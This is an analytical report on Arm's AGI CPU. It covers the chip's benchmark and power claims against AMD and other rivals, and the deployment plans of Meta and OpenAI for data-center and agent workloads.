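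Some extra saving is plausible, since cooler chips need less power for fans. But if the other parts of an Arm server also needed 700 watts, the server would use 1,300 watts, and only 17 would fit in the power that 13 AMD servers use. Arm's lead per rack would then fall to about 1.6 times. Arm's own air-cooled rack design gives a middle value of about 1.85 times, since it allows 1,200 watts for two CPUs and 24 kilowatts would therefore support 20 servers.

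Power also explains how Arm's chip can be slower than an x86 chip while a rack of them does more work. On MySQL, Arm's chip was 12% slower, but with 21 to 23 servers against 13, its rack would still do 1.4 to 1.6 times as much work. The published rack figures are 1.7 times for tool calls, 2.2 times for reasoning and planning (which includes vector databases and caches), and 2 times for end-to-end tasks. Milvus, a vector database, would reach only about 1.5 to 1.7 times, so some other reasoning and planning workload must have done much better.

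The comparison also depends on the choice of AMD chip. Arm used the EPYC 9755 for its headline comparison and the EPYC 9965 for its sandbox comparison. Both have a 500-watt TDP, but the 9965 has 192 smaller cores, which works out to 2.6 watts per core, compared with 3.9 for the 9755 and 2.2 for Arm's chip. Although its cores are slower, the 9965 is arguably the more natural competitor for racks full of sandboxes.

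The power advantage is still real. Even at 1.6, a company with a fixed power supply could do far more work with the same electricity. But the gain depends on power being the limit. An operator with spare power but too few chips would care about the 20%, or the result for its own software, as well as the price of each CPU.

### Ten billion dollars per gigawatt

The launch release, as reproduced by IT-Online, says the twofold advantage saves up to $10 billion in capital spending per gigawatt of AI data center. Haas's estimate that a gigawatt site today has 30 million CPU cores allows a rough check. Those cores would fill about 3,700 of Arm's air-cooled racks. If x86 servers needed twice as many racks, choosing Arm would save the cost of another 3,700.

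Each rack saved would have to cost about $2.7 million, or $45,000 per CPU including its share of the server, for the total saving to reach $10 billion. That is very expensive for an air-cooled rack without accelerators. The saving would be larger if the x86 racks cost more than Arm's, but they would have to cost far more for it to reach $10 billion.

The claim looks more plausible with Haas's forecast of 120 million cores, or about 14,700 of Arm's racks. The savings would then be $680,000 for each rack avoided, or about $11,000 per CPU. A server with a lot of memory could cost that much. But the x86 alternative would need around 29,400 racks, and at 36 kilowatts each they could draw about 1,060 megawatts, which is more than the entire gigawatt even without any accelerators.

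The largest saving seems to require a comparison with a data center that nobody could build. Savings in buildings and power equipment might contribute something, and Arm's "up to" also covers smaller savings. A more cautious reading is that a lower-power chip saves money in proportion to the number of CPUs a site needs. At today's ratios, that is probably much less than $10 billion per gigawatt.

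### Newer rivals

AMD introduced the EPYC 9755's generation in 2024. Its successor, code-named Venice and now called the EPYC 9006 series, uses newer Zen 6 cores. HardverFokusz.hu reported in October that AMD was also preparing Helion, a complete rack of Zen 6 CPUs. In late 2026 and 2027, companies will be choosing between the AGI CPU and these products, so the October comparison may soon be out of date.

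AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* estimates that a 64-core Venice has 27% more performance per core than Nvidia's 88-core Vera, and that a 96-core Venice has 11% more. After accounting for the number of cores, the 64-core Venice would be about 8% slower than Vera overall and the 96-core version about 21% faster. These are a competitor's projections, and they don't show how either Venice chip would compare with Arm's 136 Neoverse cores.

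Vera is Arm-based too, and its main advantage is memory bandwidth. SoftwareSeni lists it at 1.2 terabytes per second, or about 13.6 gigabytes per second for each of its 88 cores. That is more than twice the per-core bandwidth of Arm's 136-core version and about the same as that of the 64-core version. Vera can also read the memory of Nvidia's GPUs over a direct link, which makes it a strong head node in an all-Nvidia system. Arm's chip connects through ordinary PCIe and CXL, so it suits buyers who want to combine it with accelerators from several companies or run agents on racks without accelerators.

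The October tests compared Arm's chip with AMD's, so there is less information for a comparison with Intel's. Intel's current Xeons can use MRDIMMs, a type of memory module that runs at the same 8,800 megatransfers per second as the fastest memory in Arm's specification. Arm's memory speed is therefore not unusual, and any advantage over Intel would have to come from the Arm chip's cores, latency or lower power use.

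Both x86 companies also have an advantage in software compatibility, which speed tests don't measure. Existing x86 programs don't run directly on an Arm CPU, so their developers have to recompile them and sometimes change them. A company such as Meta controls most of its own software and can do this once for many servers. Moving to Arm is harder for an agent that works on customers' code, because it may need to run whatever those customers use. According to TrendForce figures that 彦秋 cites, x86 chips made up almost 90% of the server CPU market in 2025, so a lot of that code likely comes from x86 machines. AMD advertises this compatibility as "x86 software continuity".

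Independent testing of CPUs for agents has only just begun. Roach (2026) described a first attempt in *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI*, published on 29 October by the technology site Tom's Hardware. His test measures how much agentic work a CPU can do without a GPU. That should make it easier to repeat on different machines, and it excludes the model's speed, which distorts the percentages in many studies of agents. The test can't measure how well a CPU keeps accelerators busy, so head nodes need a separate one. For now, most of the public evidence on the AGI CPU's speed comes from Arm, including its demonstrations of financial work and video streaming.

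## What does Meta plan to deploy?

### From a leak to a partnership

The first public sign that Meta wanted a chip from Arm came on 13 February 2025, 13 months before the launch, when the Financial Times reported that Arm would sell its own processor and had secured Meta as one of the first customers. Bajwa (2025) summarised the story for Reuters in *Arm secures Meta as first customer for ambitious new chip project*. The FT's unnamed sources described a server CPU with a common base that Arm could customise for clients including Meta, and expected Haas to unveil it as early as that summer. Arm declined to comment.

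Most of this was right, but the launch came in March 2026 rather than the summer of 2025, and the customisation is hard to see in a product line whose three versions differ mainly in core count.

In October 2025, Arm and Meta announced a multi-year partnership. Arm wrote that Meta's ranking and recommendation systems, which decide what people see on Facebook and Instagram, would run on servers with Neoverse cores, and that these would be faster and use less power than x86 systems. The announcement described software in some detail but didn't mention a new chip. heise online's *Meta relies more on ARM for AI on Facebook and Instagram* noted that the companies disclosed no hardware projects or payments. Neither was taking a stake in the other, unlike in the deal OpenAI and AMD had announced days earlier.

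Work on the chip must have been well advanced by then. One of Arm's CSS customers took almost 18 months to get a working chip, and 18 months before the launch was September 2024, a few months before the Financial Times story. The October partnership was therefore probably the software half of a project whose hardware the companies had not yet disclosed.

Arm also promised less in October than it did later. It promised "performance-per-watt parity" across Meta's infrastructure but did not say what it was comparing against. If it meant x86, Arm expected to save power on ranking and recommendation but not across the rest of Meta's servers. By March, Meta was calling the AGI CPU far more efficient than "legacy CPUs". The new chip may explain the difference, since the October promise was about Neoverse in general.

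### What Meta brought to the design

It's hard to tell how much engineering Meta did as co-developer. In Meta's March announcement, Janardhan says Meta "worked alongside Arm to develop" the chip, and Haas credits Meta with "infrastructure expertise", but neither names a feature that exists because of Meta. A co-developer might design circuits and test prototypes, or it might mainly supply requirements.

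The cores are standard Neoverse V3 cores, which Arm also licenses to others. Meta more likely influenced the choices around them, such as the number of cores in a package, the memory channels and the power limit. Meta says it wanted "massive compute power in limited space", which fits a chip with 136 cores and a TDP of 300 watts. But Cloudflare or SAP might have asked for much the same, so the finished chip is weak evidence of who asked for what.

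Meta worked with Arm to tune software for Neoverse and has designed a board and a rack for the chip. Uko lists it among the companies that helped Arm develop the October test method. Meta's largest contribution may have been commercial, because a first customer of its size gave Arm a reason to finish a processor. Sales to other companies can spread the development cost over more chips.

### Apps, MTIA and agents

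Meta says the AGI CPU will run infrastructure for its family of apps, which includes Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and will work alongside MTIA.

The apps need a lot of ordinary computing. When someone opens Instagram, servers check the login, fetch new messages and look up which accounts the person follows. A ranking system then chooses which posts to show. Such systems typically start with a large pool of posts and look up a stored list of numbers for each post and for the person. They combine these lists to estimate how likely the person is to watch, like or share each post, and put the best ones at the top. The lookups depend mostly on memory, while combining the lists is arithmetic that may run on a CPU or an accelerator. Meta didn't mention ranking by name in its March announcement, but ranking software already tuned for Neoverse is an obvious early candidate for the new chip.

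The work alongside MTIA sounds like a head node's job, although Meta's announcement doesn't use that term.

Meta mentions agents less than Arm does. The March announcement uses the word "agentic" only once, in the quotation from Haas, while Meta's own text refers to "growing AI workloads and general purpose computing". *From deployment to open standards* (Ramirez, 2026), a post that an Arm vice president wrote for the Open Compute Project's spring summit in Europe, shows the same difference. Ramirez describes the work with Meta as a way to run agents more efficiently, but the post's quotation from Paul Saab, a Meta software engineer, refers only to "large-scale AI workloads".

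Meta ran at least some of its agents on AMD chips in September 2026. Roach (2026) reported in *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts with two cores* that Meta's Muse could pass terminal commands to an Ubuntu Linux system with two cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. The host processor was a 128-core EPYC from the same generation as the EPYC 9755, the chip Arm chose for its October comparison, so Arm's tests are quite relevant to Meta's choice.

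At two cores per agent, a 136-core Arm chip has room for 68 such systems. Together they would need 544 gigabytes of memory, less than a tenth of what the chip supports. The AMD chip has room for 64 if Muse gets whole cores, or 128 if each "core" is one of the chip's 256 threads, as is common on cloud servers. Meta may let agents share cores, and then both chips could hold many more. Still, Malhotra's suggestion of one or two coding agents per core is two to four times as many as Meta's nominal allowance for Muse would fit.

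### Moving from x86 to Arm

For much of Meta's software, moving to Arm only requires recompiling the program and every library it needs, though one missing library can delay a whole service. Code in a language such as Python often needs no changes, but it does need Arm versions of the interpreter that runs it and the fast mathematical libraries it calls.

Code that engineers have tuned by hand for x86 takes more work to move to Arm. An example is FBGEMM (Facebook GEneral Matrix Multiplication), the library that multiplies grids of numbers for Meta's recommendation models. It often uses numbers rounded to eight bits, which saves time and memory. A 512-bit vector instruction on an x86 chip processes 64 of these numbers at once, while a 128-bit instruction on an Arm core processes 16. Engineers therefore have to reorganise the calculation and check that it is still correct and fast.

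Arm says the two companies jointly tuned FBGEMM and PyTorch, the AI framework that Meta created, along with compilers and other libraries. It reports "measurable gains in inference efficiency and throughput" but gives no measurements.

Programs with several threads may also contain bugs that don't show up on x86 chips. Suppose one thread writes a result to memory and then sets a flag to mark it as ready. On x86, other cores see those two changes in that order. On Arm, they may see the flag first unless the programmer has added an instruction to prevent it, and another thread could then read an old result. Such a bug may appear only once in millions of runs, so a service that passes its tests on Arm can still fail under real traffic.

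Ramirez writes that Arm's server standards let operating systems and applications run unmodified on different makers' hardware, which makes it easier to move from one Arm server to another. Programs compiled for x86 still need to be recompiled for Arm.

Meta will also have to run both Arm and x86 servers for years. AMD says Meta plans to build on its deployments of Venice and to work with AMD on later EPYC chips. Any service that runs on both types of server needs two builds, and the software that assigns jobs has to send each build to the right type and account for differences in speed. If an Arm server can handle 20% more requests than an x86 server, splitting traffic equally leaves a sixth of the Arm server's capacity unused when the x86 server is full.

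Meta considers this kind of trouble worthwhile. Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*, which draws on remarks by Meta's Dan Rabinovitsj, describes how Meta uses many types of hardware and tries to hide the complexity from its developers. In return, Meta gets better resilience and performance, and more than one source of supply. The CPU shortage of early 2026 may have made a second source valuable enough to justify recompiling a lot of software.

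Much of what Meta and Arm have published about the move is code. According to Arm, they are contributing their optimisations to the open-source projects, so outsiders can inspect and reuse them. Outsiders can't tell from the code how many of Meta's services have moved, how long each one took or what went wrong. heise online reported in October 2025 that Meta and Arm had already adapted the relevant software, but this probably refers to the AI software Arm described, not every service behind Meta's apps.

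### Yosemite V5

Meta, which designs many of its own servers, promised in March to release its board and rack designs for the AGI CPU through the Open Compute Project "later this year". At the project's October summit, Meta and Arm gave a joint talk on scaling AI infrastructure, and Arm cited Meta's Yosemite V5 rack-scale design as an example of reusable infrastructure around the chip.

Facebook developed the Yosemite line after an experiment with small processors went badly. It had packed up to 36 of them into one enclosure and up to 540 into a rack. Most used less than 30 watts each, but they ran single threads too slowly and delayed the company's web pages. Facebook's *Introducing Yosemite* (2015) describes the replacement, which put one stronger processor of up to 65 watts on each plug-in module. The AGI CPU's TDP is more than four times that. Its many cores would be of little use to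 Meta if each were as slow as those early chips.

Later versions still put several small servers in a shared chassis. At the 2024 summit, ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, saw a Yosemite V4 with eight servers sharing a network tray. The site noted that sharing network adapters among several machines reduces cost and power use.

Code for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, describes some of V5's parts. In October 2025, Jeffery accepted code for the server's management controller, a small separate computer that monitors voltages and temperatures and responds to faults (Jeffery, 2025, *Add Meta (Facebook) Yosemite5 BMC (AST2600)*). The code covers a motherboard, a network card, an expansion board for slim solid-state drives and a board for CXL.

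The description of the code doesn't identify the main CPU. The code went to a mailing list for Arm processors, but that could be because the management controller is itself an Arm-based chip. CXL support doesn't identify the CPU either, since current x86 chips also have it. The code shows that Meta and its suppliers were working on V5 at least five months before the AGI CPU's launch.

Neither this code nor Arm's description of V5 specifies a rack's core count, power or cooling. If V5 kept V4's eight servers, with one AGI CPU in each, a chassis would have 1,088 cores, and the CPUs alone would give off about 2.4 kilowatts of heat. Seven or eight of these chassis would hold about as many CPUs as Arm's air-cooled rack, and 16 would hold as many as Supermicro's liquid-cooled 128-CPU rack.

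Meta could use either air or liquid cooling. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) describes Meta's first liquid-cooled rack for network equipment, so Meta no longer limits liquid cooling to accelerators. Supermicro's largest AGI CPU rack, which holds 336 chips, follows Open Rack Wide, a standard Meta introduced. Neither fact establishes which kind of cooling Meta chose for V5.

The October presentation may not have fulfilled Meta's promise either. Another company would need detailed specifications to build the rack, including board layouts and mechanical drawings, and these can come out months after a public presentation. It is unclear whether Meta has released them for V5. Meta has until the end of December 2026 by its own timetable.

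Arm's reference server is a separate design from Meta's. Arm describes a 350-watt board with one CPU, for a rack 21 inches wide. At the launch, Arm promised to contribute the design to the Open Compute Project, along with firmware and diagnostic tools. In the spring, Ramirez still listed the reference designs among contributions in progress. Anyone can build on Arm's design once it is available, but its release wouldn't fulfil Meta's promise to publish its own.

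### Later generations and missing details

Meta has committed to developing "multiple generations" of CPUs with Arm, and calls the AGI CPU "the first release". This is a commitment to design work and, as far as the announcement goes, doesn't oblige Meta to buy a particular number of CPUs from any generation.

A longer plan makes the software work easier to justify because Meta has to find most of its x86-specific code and thread-ordering bugs only once, and can reuse the fixes on every later Arm chip. Meta can also ask for changes after seeing how the first chip handles its traffic.

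Very little is known about the next AGI CPU. If Arm keeps to the yearly schedule that The Next Platform reported, it should appear in 2027. Arm's new Neoverse CSS N4 belongs to a different line of cores, so it is weak evidence of what Meta will get.

Meta's March announcement mentions "gigawatt-scale AI deployments" but also omits the number of chips, their price, the delivery dates and the sites. heise online thought the October partnership would probably be carried out in new data centers, and pointed to Prometheus in Ohio and Hyperion in Louisiana. Meta plans to expand Hyperion to 5 gigawatts.

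Meta agreed that Arm could sell the chip to others, which partly settles the question of exclusivity. The announcement leaves open whether Meta gets priority when chips are scarce or early access to later generations.

There is little public evidence that Meta is using the chip. In July, Wang (2026) wrote in *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028* that Arm was preparing to ship it by the end of 2026. In October, Arm described a shift to "deployment and proof", but the hardware it pointed to at the summit included partners' servers and Meta's rack design, which don't show that Meta has put the chip into service. Some AGI CPUs may well be running in Meta's laboratories or data centers already, since a co-developer normally gets early chips to test, but moving a large part of Instagram onto them would be a much bigger step.

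## How does the chip fit with Meta's other processors?

### Meta's chip suppliers

The AGI CPU was one of several large processor plans that Meta announced within ten weeks in early 2026. Meta agreed to take more chips from Nvidia on 17 February and from AMD a week later. On 11 March it published a roadmap for its own MTIA accelerators, and on 24 March it announced the Arm partnership. A month later, it agreed to rent CPUs from Amazon.

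| Supplier | Chips | Work at Meta | Size of the commitment | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell and Rubin GPUs | Training and running AI models | "Millions" over several years | February 2026, expanded in October |
| Nvidia | Grace and Vera CPUs | CPU-only servers, head nodes for Nvidia GPUs | No quantity | February 2026, expanded in October |
| AMD | Instinct GPUs | Training, running models, ranking | Up to 6 gigawatts | February 2026 |
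| AMD | EPYC CPUs | General servers, agents, head nodes for AMD GPUs | Millions already installed, no quantity for new chips | February 2026 |
| Meta, with Broadcom | MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500 | Ranking, recommendations, generative AI | Hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips already installed | March 2026 |
| Arm | AGI CPU | Meta's apps, work alongside MTIA | Several generations, no quantity | March 2026 |
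| Amazon | Graviton5 CPUs | Agents and other AI work | Tens of millions of rented cores | April 2026 |

The commitments are hard to compare because the suppliers use different units. AMD (2026) counts its GPUs in gigawatts. Nvidia promised millions of chips but, as TechInformed noted, did not say how many it would deliver each year or how many would go to Meta's own data centers and how many to those of cloud partners.

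Amazon gives the size of its Graviton deal with Meta as "tens of millions" of cores. A Graviton5 chip has 192 cores, according to Network World's *Meta’s compute grab continues* (2026). The deal would therefore involve roughly 104,000 chips if it covers 20 million cores, which is about the least that "tens of millions" could mean. Twenty million is two-thirds of the 30 million cores that Haas estimated for a one-gigawatt AI data center. Amazon keeps the chips, and TechRadar's *Tens of millions of Graviton cores* explains that the price includes the infrastructure, networking and power around them. Quartz (2026) describes the deal as worth billions of dollars and, citing CNBC, says it will last at least three years.

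Some of the suppliers are also investing in Meta. In October, *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Nvidia would buy $3 billion of Meta's stock and AMD $1 billion, and that Broadcom would apparently add another $1 billion. Meta was raising money for its data centers at the time. The same day, Meta agreed to use more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs.

The $5 billion is less than 4% of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the latest forecast is $135 billion to $145 billion. The bottom of the range was $115 billion in February and $130 billion in July. The forecast covers chips, buildings, networks and the principal Meta repays on finance leases (Meta, 2026). Meta probably counts most of the rent for Amazon's CPUs as an ordinary running cost, outside the forecast.

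A higher forecast for Meta's spending is weak evidence of a bigger order for the AGI CPU. Child puts yearly data center CPU sales to all buyers at $24 billion, about a sixth of Meta's planned spending, so Meta could double its CPU purchases without changing its total spending very much.

### Competitors and complements

The AGI CPU competes for workloads with AMD's x86 CPUs, Nvidia's Grace and Vera, and Amazon's Graviton. GPUs and MTIA chips complement Arm's chip, because more accelerators create more work for CPUs.

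But an order for accelerators often determines which CPU comes with them. Nvidia builds its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. If Meta bought a million Rubin GPUs in these racks, it would also get 500,000 Vera CPUs, with a total of 44 million cores. AMD's Helios rack likewise combines 72 AMD GPUs with EPYC CPUs. Arm can't compete for the head nodes in either rack, so it can compete only for MTIA servers, CPU racks for agents and the ordinary servers that run Meta's apps.

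The AGI CPU also faces competition from Nvidia's CPUs at Meta. The February agreement with Nvidia included standalone servers with Grace CPUs, which Bloomberg's *Meta Deepens Nvidia Ties With Pact for ‘Millions’ of Chips* (2026) described as a first for Meta. Tom's Hardware reported that Ian Buck, a senior Nvidia executive, said Meta was getting up to twice the performance per watt on certain workloads. Buck was describing his own company's product, and those workloads could be a small part of Meta's computing, but his claim is very close to the one Arm makes for the AGI CPU. Nvidia and Meta said that large deployments of Nvidia's Vera CPUs without GPUs could begin in 2027, when Arm's second AGI CPU should also appear.

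Meta's clearest statement about agents concerns Graviton, not the AGI CPU. In Meta's April announcement (2026), Janardhan says Graviton will run "the CPU-intensive workloads behind agentic AI". Amazon says such workloads include code generation, search and coordinating multi-step tasks, and Arm also advertises its own chip for all three.

Meta may have chosen Graviton because it was available sooner. Amazon could offer servers in data centers that already had power and cooling, while Arm was still preparing to ship the AGI CPU in July. Graviton could therefore be a stopgap, but the reported term of at least three years makes that less likely, because Meta would still be renting Graviton well after the AGI CPU should be widely available.

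Graviton, Grace, Vera and the AGI CPU all use Arm's instruction set, so most of the work of moving a program from x86 to one of them also prepares it for the others. This makes the work more valuable to Meta than it would be with the AGI CPU alone, but it also makes the AGI CPU easier to replace. If the AGI CPU is late or too expensive, Meta can run the same software on Graviton or Vera with only some retuning, and Arm then collects a royalty instead of the price of a chip.

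### MTIA's roadmap

Meta started MTIA with chips for running its ranking and recommendation models. Meta (2026) reports using hundreds of thousands of them for ads and ordinary posts, and calls them much more cost-efficient than general-purpose chips for that work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference*, Meta develops the chips with Broadcom. StorageReview reports that TSMC manufactures them and that they use RISC-V, an open instruction set that competes with Arm's.

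The MTIA 300, which trains ranking and recommendation models, was in production by March 2026. Its three successors are mainly for generative AI. Meta can connect 72 MTIA 400 chips into one group, the same number as in Nvidia's rack. According to xpu.pub (2026), the MTIA 450 is due in early 2027. It doubles the memory bandwidth and performs four-bit arithmetic 75% faster. Bandwidth matters because a chip has to read much of a language model from memory for each token it generates. The MTIA 500, due in late 2027, divides the computing among four smaller dies and brings a similar increase in speed and bandwidth.

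This is a fast schedule for chips. Meta says a design often takes two years to reach production, and AI models may change in that time, so it prefers smaller, more frequent steps. A CPU with ordinary PCIe connections suits this approach. Meta could put a new MTIA chip next to the same CPU, or replace the CPU and keep the accelerators, without waiting for one supplier to redesign both.

### The CPU in an MTIA server

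Suppose an MTIA server has to rank 500 posts for each of several Instagram users. The CPU receives the requests and gathers the stored numbers that describe each user and post. It arranges them in the format the model needs, combines the requests into a batch, copies the batch to the MTIA chip's memory and starts the calculation. The MTIA chip scores every post. The CPU then reads the scores, applies rules such as a limit on posts from one account, and returns the final lists.

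The CPU can prepare the next batch while the MTIA accelerator processes the current one. If preparation takes six milliseconds and processing takes four, the accelerator sits idle for two of every six milliseconds. More or faster CPU cores could cut preparation to four milliseconds and raise the server's output by half. Beyond that, a better CPU wouldn't help, because the accelerator would be the bottleneck.

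For a chatbot, the CPU also has to decide which conversations share the next step of the calculation. This can be demanding when thousands of people are waiting for answers of different lengths.

The number of CPUs per accelerator depends on the server. If each accelerator used 16 PCIe lanes, 72 MTIA chips would need at least 12 AGI CPUs, and more if some lanes went to network cards. Nvidia's rack has 36 CPUs for 72 GPUs. At these two ratios, 100,000 MTIA chips would need about 17,000 to 50,000 CPUs. Even the higher figure is less than half the minimum size of the Graviton deal, so head nodes for MTIA alone would probably not make Meta a very large customer for Arm.

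Meta could use Vera for this job, since Nvidia sells it separately. Nvidia lists many cloud companies that plan to deploy it, including Cloudflare and Oracle, which are also AGI CPU customers. But Vera's direct link to Nvidia GPUs is of no use with MTIA. Meta would also depend on Nvidia for servers partly meant to reduce that dependence. Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026) describes MTIA as an effort to cut costs and rely less on outside chipmakers. If Vera became scarce, Nvidia would have a good reason to put the available chips in its own racks, where each one helps sell two GPUs.

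These reasons to avoid an Nvidia CPU don't explain why Meta would choose Arm's. AMD's EPYC also connects to accelerators through PCIe, and Meta had hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips in service alongside other CPUs before it could have deployed the AGI CPU in volume. Arm therefore has to offer Meta something more, such as lower power use, a better price or more CPUs than AMD can supply.

### Three ways to get an Arm server CPU

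Meta helped Arm develop a CPU for general sale. It could instead have relied on Nvidia's CPUs or designed its own from Arm's technology, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do. Meta was discussing a licence for a Compute Subsystem, which would have let it design its own, when it asked Arm for a finished chip.

A company that designs its own CPU has the most control. It can choose the number of cores, leave out features it doesn't need and plan the chip together with its accelerators, as Google can with Axion. It also keeps the chip to itself, which is valuable to Amazon because a business that wants Graviton has to rent it from Amazon's cloud. But Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so an exclusive CPU would bring it few extra customers.

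Child's simplified example of a $1,000 chip gives a rough idea of the cost. If Meta could have the chip made for the same $500 as Arm and paid the $100 royalty for a Compute Subsystem, it would save $400 per chip, but it would also have to pay for the design. If the design cost $400 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, Meta would break even after a million chips. At the lower margins Arm expects at first, Meta would save $200 to $300 per chip and would need 1.3 to 2 million chips to break even.

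Meta might be able to use that many. It has installed millions of AMD CPUs, though over several generations, and it now divides its purchases among more suppliers. As lead partner, it may also pay Arm less than other customers, which would make designing its own chip harder to justify. On cost alone, then, a moderate change in price or volume could reverse the choice.

The supply of engineers may have mattered more. Even with a Compute Subsystem, Meta would have needed a team to finish the chip, test it and prepare it for manufacturing while developing four MTIA chips in two years. Having Arm do this work frees those engineers for accelerators, where Meta has a specific workload and can save much more money per chip.

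Buying from Nvidia takes the least design work, since Meta gets a finished CPU that it can test before ordering more. But Nvidia decides what goes into each new version and when it arrives. Meta has some influence because it accounts for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue, though Nvidia's other customers may want something different.

By developing a chip with Arm, Meta gets an early say in the design without having to build all of it or bear the whole cost. In return, Meta gives up exclusivity, so OpenAI, which competes with it in AI models and assistants, can buy the same processor. That is probably a small loss, since a general-purpose CPU does little to make one company's models better than another's.

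A more serious risk for Meta is that Arm might delay or cancel a successor Meta is counting on if those other buyers order too few chips. With its own design, Meta could keep developing successors for as long as its own demand justified the expense.

Meta has given some of its reasons. In the March announcement, it said its data centers are outgrowing traditional CPUs, and Janardhan mentioned performance density and a plan spanning several generations. In April he called diversifying Meta's sources of computing "a strategic imperative". The savings on design and staff are inferred from how the industry works. The idea that Meta wants a stronger position when it negotiates with Nvidia and AMD is also an inference, although having several suppliers for the same work would normally strengthen a company's position.

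### Is Meta replacing x86?

Meta's agreements with AMD suggest that it is not moving away from x86, although its Graviton agreement, purchases of Grace and partnership with Arm could together look like the start of such a move. TechRadar called the Graviton agreement a "major blow to AMD and Intel ambitions".

In February, AMD named Meta as a lead customer for Venice and for a later x86 CPU called Verano, which AMD is optimising for specific workloads. Meta (2026) confirmed that the two companies would align their plans for chips, systems and software. By July, four months after the AGI CPU's launch, AMD reported that Meta was testing Venice systems in its labs and preparing to deploy them at scale. Arm's chip doesn't seem to have led Meta to skip the next x86 generation.

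Dina (2026) reports in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta* that the first AMD Helios racks were running at Meta in October but were still in testing. Dina also reports that Muse still used EPYC CPUs then, although agents are Arm's main sales argument for the AGI CPU.

Some of Meta's future x86 purchases come with its GPU order. AMD's first gigawatt of GPUs for Meta uses Venice as the head node CPU. Meta also has a strong financial reason to complete the order, because AMD has given it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares in stages as the GPUs ship. The last stage requires a share price of $600, according to ServeTheHome. At that price, all the shares would be worth $96 billion. The right depends on GPU shipments rather than CPU sales, but as long as AMD builds its racks with EPYC, Meta can't easily buy the GPUs without the CPUs.

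Meta would need a huge number of AGI CPUs to replace its existing x86 CPUs. If "millions" means two million EPYCs averaging 64 cores each, that is 128 million cores, and matching them core for core would take about 940,000 AGI CPUs. Newer cores do more work, so Meta would need fewer in practice. It would also have to port every program that still depends on x86 to Arm.

The evidence doesn't rule out a gradual shift away from x86. AMD said "millions" of CPUs in February and July, and *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta* (Lilly, 2026) reports the same word in October. That figure covers several generations of CPUs, so it doesn't show whether Meta's yearly purchases are rising or falling. Meta could also buy more x86 chips while their share of its new servers shrinks. If it went from buying 90 x86 servers out of 100 to 120 out of 200, its x86 purchases would rise by a third while their share fell from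 90% to 60%. AMD's sales also show little about Intel, which could lose business at Meta to both AMD and Arm.

For now, Meta is adding Arm CPUs to a fleet that still depends heavily on x86. A decision to stop buying x86 CPUs for a major service, such as Instagram or Muse, would be a better sign that Arm is replacing x86. Meta's work on Venice and Verano suggests that it isn't planning to stop buying x86 CPUs across its data centers soon.

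## What does OpenAI plan to deploy, and where would the chip sit in its hardware?

### Katti's statement

OpenAI seems to have explained its plans for the AGI CPU only once, in a three-sentence statement that Arm published alongside those of other partners. Sachin Katti, then OpenAI's head of industrial compute, said that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every day, companies build products on the API (the interface through which other software uses OpenAI's models), and programmers rely on Codex. He said the chip would play an important role as OpenAI grows, "strengthening the orchestration layer that coordinates large scale AI workloads". He also expected it to improve efficiency, performance and bandwidth.

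Katti had been Intel's chief technology and AI officer, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Taps Intel’s Sachin Katti to Build Compute Backbone for AGI*, so he presumably knows the x86 alternatives well. But his statement is entirely about the future. ITPro's *Arm’s new CPU represents a major shift for the AI data center* took it to mean that OpenAI would use the chip for "future projects", while Arm's launch release included OpenAI among the customers deploying it.

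Uko reported that OpenAI helped Arm develop the October test method, which is the clearest later sign of the two companies working together. OpenAI's engineers have therefore probably thought about how to compare CPUs for agents. It's unclear how much they contributed, and helping to design a test doesn't show that OpenAI has ordered the chip.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many chips it wants, what it will pay, where or when it will deploy them, or whether it will buy them or rent them from a cloud company.

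### What an orchestration layer does

An orchestration layer is software that decides where and when each piece of work runs. Suppose a law firm's program sends OpenAI a question about a long contract already under discussion with the model. A CPU checks the firm's account and looks for accelerators running the right model. One group has a two-second queue but still holds the earlier calculations about the contract. Another is free but would need five seconds to process the contract again, so the router should choose the first group. A scheduler then fits the question into a batch with other customers' requests, and a CPU returns the answer.

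If the request goes to Codex, the same layer may also have to find a machine for a sandbox, start it, pass on the model's tool calls and shut it down afterwards. Katti named the products but didn't mention these jobs.

| Job | What Katti said | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating AI workloads | Named as the chip's purpose | – |
| Routing requests | Not mentioned | A normal part of orchestration |
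| Scheduling accelerators | Not mentioned | Likely, since Arm advertises the chip for it |
| Serving the API | Named the API as a product | That the chip will handle API requests |
| Running tools and sandboxes | Named Codex as a product | That Codex's sandboxes will run on the chip |

The phrase may be partly marketing. Bhattacharjee also writes that the chip "strengthens the orchestration layer", and Arm's product page says it manages accelerators and coordinates thousands of agents. Because Arm and OpenAI use nearly the same words, the wording is a poor guide to how OpenAI has arranged its data centers.

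The size of OpenAI's order could depend on which of these jobs the chip does. If 500 million people each sent ChatGPT ten messages a day, and each message took 50 milliseconds of one core's time for routing and similar work, that would occupy an average of about 2,900 cores, or 21 AGI CPUs. Even with ten times as many to cover busy hours and failures, OpenAI would need only about 200. A million Codex sandboxes running at once, with one core each, would need more than 7,000. On these illustrative numbers, OpenAI would probably be a small customer if it used the chip only to direct traffic.

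In July, Haas described OpenAI's use of the chip as largely for head nodes. Unlike a head node, a router or a sandbox can run far from the accelerators, even in a separate building. Katti's mention of bandwidth fits a head node fairly well, because its CPU spends much of its time moving data. It also fits Arm's general sales argument for the chip.

### Who would own the chips?

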